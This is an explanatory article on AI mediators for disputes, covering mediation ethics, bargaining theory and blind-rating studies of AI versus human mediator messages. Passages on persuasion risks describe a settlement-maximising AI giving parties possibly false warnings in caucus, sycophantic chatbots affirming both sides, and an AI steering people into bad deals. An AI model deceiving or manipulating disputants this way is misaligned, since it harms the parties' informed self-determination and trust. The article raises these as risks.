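# AI Mediators for Human Disputes: Feasibility, Testing and the Risks of Persuasion

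## Mediation, and what it would mean for AI to do it better

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute reach a voluntary agreement but has no power to impose one. Divorcing couples, neighbours, companies that disagree over a contract, and employers and unions all use it. The people or organisations in the dispute are called the disputants, or the parties. An AI mediator is a system built on a large language model (LLM) that takes the third party's role alone or works beside a human mediator. LLMs are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have increasingly tested AI mediators since about 2024, and the claim that they mediate "better than a human" now comes up often, though it can mean several things.

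### The mediator's role

The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty on cross-border settlement agreements, describes a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". An arbitrator has that authority and decides the dispute after hearing both sides. In a United Nations lecture on the convention, Morris-Sharma likewise says that the parties to a mediation make the settlement themselves, rather than receiving a decision from outside as they would in arbitration. Negotiation is the bargaining between the parties, which can happen without a third person.

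Mediation is also related to content moderation on online platforms, where staff or software remove hostile posts and punish the people who write them. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) object that removing posts does not resolve the underlying quarrel, so the hostility can return. A mediator would follow the quarrel and try to calm it.

Disputes are also harder to settle than ordinary deals. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes a dispute as a negotiation around a perceived wrong, in which one side makes a claim and the other rejects it. Showing anger can win a concession in deal-making, but in a dispute it tends to provoke anger in return and make both sides less willing to compromise. A mediator therefore has to manage the parties' emotions as well as the terms of a settlement.

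UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on trade law, describes a typical mediation as starting with a discussion of how to proceed, followed by opening statements, a search for options and the drafting of a settlement. It may take one day or several. The mediator meets with the parties both together and in caucus, which Israel, a lawyer and mediator, defines as a meeting between the mediator and one party in the other's absence. Some mediators also interview the parties privately before the first joint session, which is called pre-mediation or pre-caucusing. In caucus, a party may admit things that would weaken their position if the other side heard them, such as their willingness to take less than they are asking.

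Mediators differ in how far they push. A facilitative mediator runs the conversation, asks questions and summarises, and leaves the ideas for settlement to the parties. An evaluative mediator also gives opinions: how strong each side's case is, what a court would probably do, what figure would be reasonable. In practice the two shade into each other. Wissler (2017), in *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*, a review for the American Bar Association, sorts what mediators do into seven kinds of action:

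- pressing the parties or directing them
- offering recommendations, evaluations or opinions
- drawing out the parties' own suggestions
- addressing emotions, relationships and hostility
- building trust and structuring the agenda
- caucusing before the mediation
- caucusing during it

*AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a dispute that nearly ended in impasse. A landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor of a terminated lease, and the guarantor refused to go above $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and kept the answer, $275,000, to himself. Both sides agreed to accept the hidden number if they could not settle on their own, then resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000. They reached that settlement themselves, but the fallback was closer to arbitration because it bound them to a number ChatGPT had already picked.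 Chatbots will give a number to anyone who asks, which makes it easy to slide from mediation into arbitration.

The profession's ethics rest on three principles. The usual American reference for them is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. Self-determination means that each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome, including whether to leave. Impartiality means freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and mediators must also avoid conduct that looks partial. Confidentiality covers everything the mediator learns and is strictest for the caucus, a private session with one party. Without the consent of the person who disclosed it, the mediator may not pass information from a caucus to anyone "directly or indirectly". For example,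 if a landlord says in caucus that $250,000 would be enough, and the mediator then proposes exactly that amount to the tenant, the mediator has arguably disclosed the landlord's secret even without repeating the landlord's words.

### Joint gains

Some agreements are worth more to both sides than others. Take a buyer who wants a refund and has posted a bad review, and a seller who wants to keep the money and have the review taken down. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much each issue matters to them. The buyer puts 80 on the refund and 20 on keeping the review up. The seller puts 30 on keeping the money and 70 on getting the review removed.

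| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, review stays | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No refund, review removed | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Half refund, review half softened | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Full refund, review removed | 80 | 70 | 150 |

Splitting each issue down the middle looks fair and gives each side 50. Trading the issues gives the buyer 80 and the seller 70. The extra value is the joint gain, and it exists only because the two sides weigh the issues differently.

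A dispute's integrative potential is how far the parties' priorities differ. Hale and Gratch measure it by treating each party's points as a vector and taking one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. Parties with identical priorities score 0 and have nothing to trade, because every way of dividing the issues adds up to the same total. Parties who care about entirely different things score 1. The buyer and seller above score about 0.39. Angry people often miss possible trades, because finding one means telling the other side what matters most to them, which the other side could exploit.

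### What a machine would have to do

Researchers who build AI mediators have had to divide the job into steps that a program can carry out. *Robots in the Middle* (2024) has three: analyse the dispute, choose a type of intervention and write the message. Li and colleagues have two, judgment (finding unfair claims, emotional triggers and points of escalation) and steering (writing something that calms the exchange). In a live conversation, where the mediator cannot know how things will turn out, it must also decide when to intervene and when to stop, which makes five steps in total.

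**Following the parties.** *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a dispute as a background, a set of parties, a set of topics with fixed options, and, for each party, weights over the topics that add up to 100. Each party also has its own starting position and fallback. The mediator sees the background, the topics and the conversation so far, and has to infer everything else, including what the parties feel. Hale and Gratch instead show the mediator both parties' priorities from the start. This removes much of the inference, so success in such a set-up is mostly evidence about the later steps of mediation. A working mediator is between these two cases, because parties disclose some of what they want and distort some of it.

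**Deciding when to speak.** After each message the mediator can step in or stay silent. Chatbots ordinarily answer every message, so a designer has to add the option of silence. Hale and Gratch instruct their mediators to let the parties resolve things alone if they can, and list five reasons to step in: escalation, deadlock, misunderstanding, a demand the other side cannot meet, and a request from a party. In their software, one model rates the need to intervene from one to ten, and a second, larger model writes a message only when the rating is above seven. *CC-Mediation* (2026), a test of mediation across cultures, warns its model that an early intervention misses the disagreement and a late one lets it harden.

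**Deciding what to say.** The mediator's message might ask a question, clear up a misreading or restate an accusation as a request. Two people who distrust each other will both read it, so much of what works in an ordinary chat is unsuitable. For example, "That must have been very frustrating" comforts the buyer but may make the seller think the mediator has taken the buyer's side.

**Proposing terms.** Once the mediator knows the weights, it can find the trade in the table above by arithmetic. With real parties it has to guess the weights, and several packages may beat the compromise while favouring different sides, so the mediator is already using influence when it chooses which one to mention first. A strictly facilitative mediator would propose nothing and try to get the parties to find the package themselves.

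**Knowing when to stop.** Yun and colleagues note that LLMs have no natural stopping point. When models play the disputants, they can keep talking after they have reached an agreement or repeat themselves, so the researchers end each run when every party signals consensus, when one walks away, or after 100 turns. Knowing when to stop is harder for a mediator, because some disputes should end without a deal when a party has a better option elsewhere, and some mediations should not continue at all. Under the *Model Standards*, a mediator who can no longer be impartial must withdraw, and one who learns of domestic abuse or violence between the parties must take appropriate steps, up to ending the process.

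### Better than which human?

The most modest claim is that an AI mediator is better than no mediator. Testing it requires running the same dispute without a third party, because many disputes settle on their own.

The next claim is that the AI is better than a novice mediator, a person without mediation training who plays the role in a study, often a crowd worker recruited online. This is not necessarily a higher bar than the first claim, because a clumsy intervention can make a quarrel worse. A system could beat novices and still leave the parties no better off than if no one had intervened, so a study needs both comparisons.

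A claim about the typical professional mediator, someone trained and practising, is much stronger. It is also vaguer than it looks, because family and labour mediators do different work, and a system might match one but be useless in place of the other. The strongest claim is that AI is better than the best professionals, those whom the parties to a large commercial case or a border conflict would try to hire.

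The relevant bar depends on what help the parties would otherwise get. A tenant and a landlord arguing over a $600 deposit would usually have no mediator, so a system that clears the lowest bar is already useful to them. Governments trying to end a war can call on very good mediators, so the lowest bar is irrelevant to them. When the AI works beside a professional, the right comparison is the same professional without it.

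Average performance also doesn't show whether mediators share the same weaknesses. Human mediators have different blind spots, each affecting only that mediator's own cases, whereas a single model might mediate a million disputes with the same blind spot in all of them.

### Better by what measure?

Settlement is the easiest outcome to count but probably the most misleading, because a mediator can raise the settlement rate by wearing down whichever party tires first. Under the *Model Standards*, a mediator may not undermine the parties' self-determination to raise settlement rates, and should not accept a fee that depends on the result. A company that trains its AI mediator to maximise settlements, or advertises its settlement rate, creates the incentive those rules are meant to remove.

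A second measure is the total value of the agreement, which researchers can calculate when they know the parties' priorities. But the total doesn't show how that value is divided. Three of the four outcomes in the table add up to 100, and in two of them one side gets everything. Fairness therefore needs its own measure, which covers both the terms and the process, including whether each side got a proper hearing and whether the mediator favored one of them.

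Durability is whether the agreement holds. Wissler groups it with settlement, counting the motions and enforcement actions that parties file in court afterwards. But a settlement may not last if someone signs under pressure and regrets it a week later. Durability also takes the longest to measure, and an hour-long experiment cannot measure it at all.

The last measure is the parties' own experience. Researchers often measure this with the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire on how negotiators feel about the outcome, the process, themselves and the relationship. Wissler puts the views of the parties' lawyers in a separate category, which seems wise because a lawyer may be pleased with a session that the client found humiliating. The parties' ratings can also mislead, since a mediator that sympathises with everyone might get excellent ratings but settle very few disputes.

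### Why people want AI mediators, and why others worry

Yun and colleagues describe skilled human mediators as scarce, and for a small claim even a modest fee can exceed the sum in dispute. Part of the appeal of an LLM is that it costs little per conversation and is available without an appointment.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, hopes for much more. It argues in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* that many mutually beneficial deals never happen because reaching them is too slow or requires revealing too much. One of its proposals is a system that interviews between 3 and 300 people privately, maps where they agree and disagree, and redrafts a proposal until it has as much support as possible. Another gives each party an AI delegate and places a neutral AI mediator between the delegates, which receives private information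 from each side without revealing it to the others. Forethought treats AI arbitration, where the system decides the outcome, as a separate technology. It thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for handling powerful AI safely, because competing developers will otherwise tend to race.

In *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, invites proposals for tools that improve negotiation and conflict resolution. It includes climate change and armed conflict among high-stakes problems. It also asks applicants to state what they count as a beneficial outcome, and suggests comparing results with human performance where possible. Success in mediating a dispute over a refund is weak evidence that an AI could mediate a peace negotiation.

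Both organisations also see dangers. Forethought points out that tools which help people reach agreement will also help companies fix prices and small groups plot coups. The foundation's report on its 2025 summer retreat, *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation*, lists the risk that such systems could improperly influence the decisions they are meant to assist, for example through biases in their training data. It also lists misuse by malevolent actors and the possible benefit to authoritarian governments.

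Within a single dispute, the worry is that an AI mediator that can persuade a furious person to accept a good deal can probably also persuade them to accept a bad one. In caucus, it meets each side privately, so neither can check what it tells the other. Many chatbots are also sycophantic, meaning they tend to affirm whoever is talking to them, and a sycophantic mediator could leave both parties more convinced after these meetings that they were right.

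The parties can also mislead the mediator. Forethought concedes that a party will sometimes do best by misrepresenting its position to a neutral system, and that no design can entirely remove this incentive without giving up many good deals. This limit comes from bargaining theory and applies to human mediators too.

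## What bargaining theory says a mediator can achieve

Since 1950, economists have worked out what rational people could gain by bargaining and how much of it they lose by keeping secrets. In their models, a mediator usually just collects messages from the parties and proposes terms, so most of the results apply to software mediators as much as to human ones.

### If the mediator knew what both sides wanted

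In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. Each person's utility function gives every possible agreement a number, and the numbers measure how strongly that person prefers one agreement to another. Nash derives them from choices between gambles. For example, someone who finds a guaranteed Buick exactly as attractive as a coin toss between a Cadillac and nothing values the Cadillac twice as highly as the Buick.

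Nash then sets out four conditions for a reasonable agreement. No other available agreement should be better for both people. If their situations are mirror images, they should gain equally. Neither ruling out agreements they would not have chosen anyway nor changing the scale of either person's numbers should make a difference. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to pick the agreement with the largest product of the two people's gains, each measured from what that person would have without a deal.

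The buyer and seller from the previous section disagree over a refund and a bad review. Without a deal, the seller keeps the money and the review stays up, which is worth 20 points to the buyer and 30 to the seller. A full refund in exchange for removing the review gives them 80 and 70, so they gain 60 and 40, and the product of their gains is 2,400. If they meet halfway on both issues, they gain 30 and 20, and the product is 600. No other combination, including partial refunds, gives a product higher than 2,400.

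The rule doesn't always maximise the total gain. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine goods without money, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Bill hands over a ball that he values at 2 and Jack at only 1. If Bill kept it, the total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. The ball partly compensates Jack, who is gaining less. If they could pay each other, they would choose the trade that maximises the total and use money to even out the gains.

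So a mediator that knew both utility functions could calculate Nash's agreement. It would still have to choose what counts as fair, because *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different conditions and reaches a different unique answer. Its rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. In our example, the buyer would remove the review in exchange for an 87.5% refund, which gives each side 70% of that maximum. The buyer would prefer Nash's rule, while the seller would prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

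### Estimating utilities with a language model

Mediator.ai, a service launched in April 2026, tries to apply Nash's solution. In *Show HN*, the launch post on Hacker News, its founder, who writes as sanity, explains that even experts struggle to write down a utility function for a complicated negotiation. LLMs are also poor at producing utilities directly, but the founder found them good at predicting which of two drafts a person would prefer. Mediator.ai therefore has an LLM interview each party and then compare draft agreements for them. It estimates utilities from these comparisons, then looks for an agreement that all parties are likely to accept using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines drafts and keeps the best ones.

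A ranking of drafts doesn't show how much better one is than another, which is why Nash needed the gambles. An LLM might pick one draft in every comparison even if the person cares only slightly about the difference. The interview also gives little basis for predicting what someone would think of a clause that nobody mentioned. The launch post reports no results from real disputes, so it is hard to tell how much these errors matter in practice.

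Other researchers have tried to use less information. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, point out that classical methods require a list of every agreement that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other, which real datasets lack. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes a mediator that asks each party only which way it would most like to move the current proposal. This question is easier to answer, but people won't necessarily answer it honestly.

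One commenter on the launch post predicted that users would demand the maximum and pretend to care more than they do. Another replied that Nash's solution doesn't depend on the scale of each person's numbers, so inflating them all has no effect. That is correct, but a party can still lie about what matters most. Suppose the seller, who really puts 30 points on the money and 70 on the review, claims to put 50 on each. The refund under Nash's rule is then only 62.5%. The seller's true gain rises from 40 to about 51, and the buyer's falls from 60 to 30.

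A third commenter objected that the method ignores power, and gave the example of someone who barely cares about an issue but can veto any deal. Nash's solution does reflect power, because it measures each side's gains from the no-deal outcome, so whoever loses least by walking away gets better terms. But it does not correct for that advantage. A tenant who will be homeless without a deal gets worse terms than one with somewhere else to go, which many people would not call fair.

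### What private information costs

The seller's lie works because the mediator cannot see the seller's real priorities. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no complete solution even in a very simple bargain, where one seller has one object, one buyer might want it, and only the price is open. They assume that:

- each person knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely the various possible values are for the other
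- the two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible
- both people care about their average gain in money and are indifferent to risk
- either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it
- nobody outside the bargain adds money

Under these conditions, no procedure can bring about every sale that would benefit both people and no others.

In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer values the object more than the seller in half of all cases, and by 1/3 on average in those cases, so a sale in every such case would yield an average gain of 1/6 over all cases. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best feasible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. On a square plot of all pairs of values, the pairs that lead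 to a sale fill a triangle with two sides of 3/4 and an area of 9/32. The average difference inside the triangle is 1/2, so the average gain over all cases is 9/64.

| Procedure | Chance of a sale | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best feasible procedure | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.5, take it or leave it | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
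| Broker who maximises profit | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

The best procedure therefore captures 84% of the gains but only 56% of the worthwhile deals, because the deals it loses are the least valuable ones. A fixed price, which requires no intelligence, gets 75% of the gains. A broker who controls the trade and keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives does worst, and takes half of the gain that is still achieved as profit. This result is a warning for any company that plans to make its money from a margin on the deals its AI mediator arranges.

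In one simple procedure that reaches 84%, the buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. Suppose the values run from $0 to $1,000, and the object is worth $400 to the seller and $600 to the buyer. Both shade their prices to get a better deal. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the seller asks for about $517 and the buyer offers about $483. They don't trade, although a sale would have been worth $200 between them.

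A mediator could make both of them honest by subsidizing the trade. If the buyer pays what the seller says the object is worth, and the seller receives what the buyer says it is worth, the buyer gains nothing by understating their own value and the seller gains nothing by overstating theirs. In the example, the buyer would pay $400, the seller would receive $600, and the mediator would have to supply the $200 difference. Over all cases the average shortfall is 1/6, as large as the entire gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy is enough.

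A mediator can't escape the limit with better questions or more rounds of talks, because the proof covers every possible procedure. It relies on the revelation principle. If both people would follow their best strategies in some bargaining process, however elaborate, a mediator could instead ask each for their true value in confidence, work out what they would have done in that process, and impose the result. Neither would have a reason to lie, since the mediator is already using their best strategy for them. A single round of honest, confidential reports can therefore achieve anything the original process can, so it is enough to prove the limit for that single round.

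The limit assumes that both people bargain as strategically as possible. Real people are often more honest, and a mediator they trust could do better than 84%. The exact percentages are also specific to this example. McAfee (2007) shows more generally, in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, that private information destroys at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

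### What could loosen the limit

Changing the theory's assumptions can help a mediator where intelligence alone cannot. For example, if a mediator can check a claim against a bank statement, an independent valuation or the terms of a rival offer, it no longer has to give the parties an incentive to be honest about it. AI may help with this checking because it can read thousands of documents cheaply. In *Game Over*, Eidenmüller (2024) expects AI to give negotiators more information and allow them to agree quickly near the middle of the bargaining range. But he also expects sophisticated negotiators, especially large businesses, to use AI to exploit whatever the other side still doesn't know.

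The second solution is a subsidy, which a court or a city might pay to avoid the public cost of litigation, though in the example it would have to be as large as everything the parties gain. Relying on repeated dealings is cheaper. An insurer that settles hundreds of claims through the same mediator cannot plausibly say each time that it has reached its limit, and a mediator that keeps records would detect the pattern. A tenant who appears once has no such record, so repeated dealings may do more to deter bluffing by large organisations than by individuals.

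Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that perfect trade is also possible when a person's wealth affects what they will pay and their preferences don't depend too strongly on private information. The other exceptions they list include markets with many buyers and sellers, where competition nearly removes the problem, but most disputes have only two sides and no market to turn to.

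### Controlling what each side learns

A mediator with no money, power or information of its own can still help by deciding how much each side learns about the other. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies two countries that must divide something or fight over it. Each is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. If they talk directly, a weak country that admits its weakness invites the other to demand more, so it has a reason to bluff.

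Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, turned this model into a game with concrete numbers. Two players divide 100 points. If they fight, only 70 are left, which a strong player takes entirely from a weak one and two equals share. Each player is strong with probability 1/2 and reports their strength to the mediator in confidence. The best plan for the mediator is:

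- two weak players: propose 50 each
- one strong and one weak: propose 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and otherwise 50 each
- two strong players: propose 50 each half the time, and otherwise refuse to mediate, which leads to a fight

The plan works because a strong player who is offered 50 can't tell whether the opponent is weak or strong. If everyone has been honest, the opponent is weak in three out of seven such cases and strong in the other four. Fighting would earn the strong player 70 points against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one, an average of 50, so they may as well accept. The occasional refusals stop weak players from claiming to be strong. The plan avoids a fight in 87.5% of cases. Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator using such a plan prevents as many fights as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision, and that for some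 values of the model's parameters it does strictly better than direct talks.

Casella and colleagues tested the plan on 72 people, mostly students, with a computer as the mediator and the plan displayed on a screen. Weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57% of the time, against 31% when they wrote directly to their opponent. But peace was no more common with the computer (55%) than with direct talk (57%), and it fell to 50% when untrained participants mediated. Another 72 people played a version with fewer strong players and a different plan, and peace was again no more common with the computer. When the researchers pooled both groups and controlled for other differences between rounds, untrained mediators did significantly worse than no mediator, and the computer did about as well as having no mediator.

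This is partly because the plan leaves strong players indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting. If even a few weak players lie, a strong player who is offered 50 does better by fighting, and honest strong players rejected more than a third of those offers. The experiment tested a program that could only exchange fixed messages, so we can learn little from it about how well an LLM could explain a proposal or build trust. It does show that people may confide more in a machine without settling more often.

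The plan also requires the mediator to walk away from some disputes that it could still settle. A human mediator who wants peace will be tempted to make one more proposal instead, and if the parties expect this, the threat to quit no longer keeps them honest. Software could be more reliable if it follows a published rule and nobody can override it. An ordinary chatbot instructed to "help the parties agree" would be at least as likely as a person to make another proposal. Professional ethics is another obstacle, because the strong player can infer from a 70 to 30 proposal that the other player confessed to being weak, so the proposal arguably reveals something said in caucus.

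Filtering helps only with certain secrets. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) prove that when the secret is what fighting would cost a country, rather than who would win, a mediator who knows only what the two sides have said can achieve nothing that direct talks could not. A country with high costs gains by pretending they are low, whether it is talking to its opponent or to the mediator. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on interstate disputes and found that mediation had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended when the mediator only passed information along and had no outside source.

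In a lawsuit, the strength of the evidence is like military strength in a war, because it affects what both sides can expect from a trial. How badly the plaintiff needs the money directly affects only the plaintiff's own ability to wait. An AI mediator that keeps confidences perfectly might therefore help with doubts about the evidence, but not with bluffs about being able to wait.

### Why a mediator who only wants peace may not be believed

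Mediators often warn one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would go to war over the Falkland Islands. Galtieri did not believe the warning, and Britain went to war. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the failure to Haig's sympathy for Britain, which gave him a reason to issue the warning even if it was false.

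Kydd then shows that a neutral mediator has the same problem. In his model, one country must decide how much to concede to another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. The mediator has independent but imperfect information about this. If the country believed a warning that the other side would fight, it would concede more, making war less likely. Believing that the other side would probably back down would have the opposite effect. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always give the warning, so the country learns nothing from it and ignores it. Only a mediator who leans somewhat towards the country it is advising is credible, because it would have said so if a smaller concession were enough. Kydd's example is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the envoy of Russia, which was aligned with Serbia. He persuaded Slobodan Milošević to accept NATO's terms in 1999.

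The evidence from wars doesn't clearly favour biased mediators. Kydd cites a study in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts, but Menninga (2023), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, found that balanced mediation made agreement more likely in civil wars between 1989 and 2005. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that mediators can be credible for reasons other than bias. A democratic government, for example, suffers politically at home if the press catches it deceiving the parties.

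A system trained to maximise settlements is in the position of Kydd's peace-seeking mediator. Suppose it tells a tenant in caucus that the landlord will go to court unless the tenant pays $100 more. The warning makes a settlement more likely whether or not it is true, so the training would reward it either way. A tenant who knows this should ignore the warning, which makes even a true warning useless, while one who doesn't may pay the $100 unnecessarily. The system could then give the landlord the same warning about the tenant.

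Some disputes should also end without a deal. In the example with values between 0 and 1, half of all pairs have no price that would suit both people. A mediator who settled 60% of all pairs' disputes would therefore have talked some people into deals that left them worse off.

The developer could instead reward accurate predictions, check them against what happens when talks fail, and publish the results. Exposure would do more damage to a model that mediates a million disputes than to a mediator with a few dozen clients, which extends Crescenzi and colleagues' argument to a larger scale. But caucuses are confidential, so an auditor would need permission to review them. Each party could also have its own AI adviser, as in Forethought's proposal for AI delegates. If Kydd is right, people will accept bad news more readily from an adviser on their own side.

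### What the models leave out

Nash's model assumes that bargainers know what they want, understand each other perfectly and choose from a fixed set of agreements. Disputants often do none of these things, and most of the room for superhuman mediation probably comes from these differences. In the sale with one price, a fixed offer gets 75% of the possible gain and no mediator can get more than 84% from fully strategic parties, so even a perfect machine could add only nine percentage points. In the dispute over the refund and the review, finding the trade between the two issues doubles the total gain compared with splitting both.

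New options can matter even more. For example, the seller might replace the product, and the buyer might then post a second review describing the fix. Nash's solution selects only from the options already listed, so someone has to propose this one first. A new term can also weaken the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit, which depends on the two ranges of values overlapping. If an extra term that costs the seller nothing raised every buyer's value by 1, buyers would value the deal at 1 to 2 and sellers at 0 to 1. A price of 1 would then suit everyone, even if they kept their values secret. An LLM trained on accounts of many thousands of settlements could plausibly suggest more such terms than a mediator who has handled a few hundred, although the parties would still have to judge which ones work for them.

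A mediator can also help with misunderstandings. Two people who have misread a contract or each other's emails can reach an impasse even though a good deal exists and neither is bluffing. Patient, careful reading helps here, and an AI can do plenty of it. An AI might also learn to detect bluffs from the way people write, which would give it information that the theorem assumes it lacks. But parties would soon have their own AIs write their messages, so this advantage may not last.

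Anger is the hardest of these to judge. An angry person may accept a loss to hurt the other side, and a mediator who calms them changes what they want as well as what they can get. The models take preferences as given, so they provide no way to judge whether such a change is an improvement. Often it clearly is, as when someone stops spending $5,000 on lawyers to win $600. But a mediator good enough at changing what people want could make almost any settlement look like a success to the people who signed it.

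## Blind ratings of AI and human mediator messages

The wording and timing of a mediator's messages matter a great deal when people are angry, although wording makes no difference in most bargaining models. The cheapest way to test both is to take a recorded or invented dispute, have a person and an AI each write the mediator's messages, and ask raters which are better without telling them who wrote which. Several claims that AI mediates better than people rest on such studies.

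### Invented disputes

*Robots in the Middle* is an early example. The researchers, led by Jinzhe Tan at the University of Montreal, wrote 50 short disputes about matters such as parcel deliveries, noise and land. Each has two messages from each side, and the mediator speaks next.

Each mediator first picked one to three types of intervention from a list of 13, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information, suggesting a break and proposing solutions. The researchers took the list from a guide by Canada's Department of Justice. The mediator then wrote one or two sentences for each type. The human mediators were the researchers themselves and six law students, none of whom worked on a dispute they had written. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. When writing its messages, GPT-4o had to use the types that the human had picked, so that the evaluators would compare only the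 writing. One evaluator per dispute compared the choices of type, and another compared the messages.

| Evaluator's verdict | Choice of intervention | Message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o better | 22 | 30 |
| About the same | 9 | 12 |
| Human better | 19 | 8 |

The researchers report that GPT-4o's choices of intervention were better than or equivalent to the human ones in 62% of cases, a figure that includes 9 ties as well as 22 wins. Counted the same way, the humans did as well or better in 56% of cases. Without the ties, GPT-4o's lead of 22 to 19 could easily be chance, but its lead of 30 to 8 on the messages is very unlikely to be. The study is therefore good evidence that the evaluators preferred GPT-4o's messages, but not that GPT-4o was better at choosing how to intervene.

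The evaluators often found GPT-4o's messages smoother and clearer. They gave lower ratings to humans who proposed very specific solutions or assigned blame. In one dispute, A asked B to take a picture of A off social media, and B refused and made fun of A. The human mediator told B "you must delete the picture" because keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a picture they both found funny instead, and the evaluator preferred this. A facilitative mediator would probably agree with the evaluator, but an evaluative one might well bring up the law, and B can hardly make an informed choice without knowing it. Evaluators with a different idea of mediation could have preferred the human's message in some of these cases.

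### Recorded disputes

The disputes in *Robots in the Middle* stop where the mediator is supposed to speak, so the study couldn't test the timing of interventions. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) tested timing on 1,782 recorded role-plays in which an online buyer and seller argued over a sports jersey without a mediator. GPT-4 read each dispute one exchange at a time and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. It didn't see how the dispute ended or how frustrated the participants later said they had been.

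The average score was 5.51 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.16 in resolved disputes. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen impasse would score higher than a randomly chosen resolved dispute about 84% of the time. Scores were also higher when participants reported more frustration. However, each dispute's score is an average over the whole conversation, including the final exchanges, when someone may already have been threatening to leave. Some of the difference therefore comes from recognising a failure that has already happened. A high score also does not mean that an intervention would have helped.

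Picking the exact moment to intervene seems to be harder. *CC-Mediation* tested this with ten-turn conversations, written by a model, between people from different cultures, with a conflict starting at a set turn. The researchers asked six models, all small or old by late 2026, to name the one turn at which a mediator should step in. The models were right between 11% and 36% of the time, while random guessing would give about 17%. The researchers found that the models tended to choose a turn by its position in the conversation, whatever the speakers had said. After further training on similar conversations, three of the models got more than 91% right. These findings are consistent with the result from the jersey disputes, because a model can notice that a conversation is going badly without finding the exact turn, and this test counted a miss by one turn as wrong.

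Hale and colleagues also compared GPT-4's messages with those of novice mediators, whom they recruited on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The novices read recorded disputes message by message and could intervene at any point. They earned a $0.50 bonus for each dispute if they intervened and it had ended in an impasse, or if they stayed silent and it had ended in a settlement. The bonus rewarded them for predicting the outcome but not for writing a good message.

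Another 106 crowd workers then each compared GPT-4 with a novice on one of 20 disputes, without knowing which was which:

| Average rating out of 10 | GPT-4 | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a resolution more likely | 7.39 | 6.33 |
| Intervenes at an appropriate point | 7.66 | 6.96 |
| Gives an appropriate justification | 7.50 | 6.63 |

When raters had to choose one message, 71 picked GPT-4's and 35 picked the novice's. The paper's chi-squared statistic, 6.29, is about half of what these counts give, but the result is statistically significant either way. A bigger concern is that the 106 raters shared only 20 disputes, about five raters per dispute, so a few careless novice messages could account for much of the gap. The researchers also used only disputes in which both GPT-4 and the novice had chosen to intervene, so the ratings can't show how often GPT-4 would interrupt people who were about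 to settle on their own.

### Flame wars on Reddit

Li and colleagues used real quarrels instead of role-plays. They collected 1,834 Reddit posts on subjects such as sport, religion and parenting, then had a model pick out those with the most hostile comments, leaving 737 threads. Twelve models then analysed each quarrel and wrote a message to calm it.

What makes mediation good depends on the dispute, so the researchers made a separate rubric for each one. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 each proposed five to ten principles for each dispute thread, GPT-4.1 merged the lists, and three human annotators corrected the result. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of human raters, then scored each model's work out of ten against these principles.

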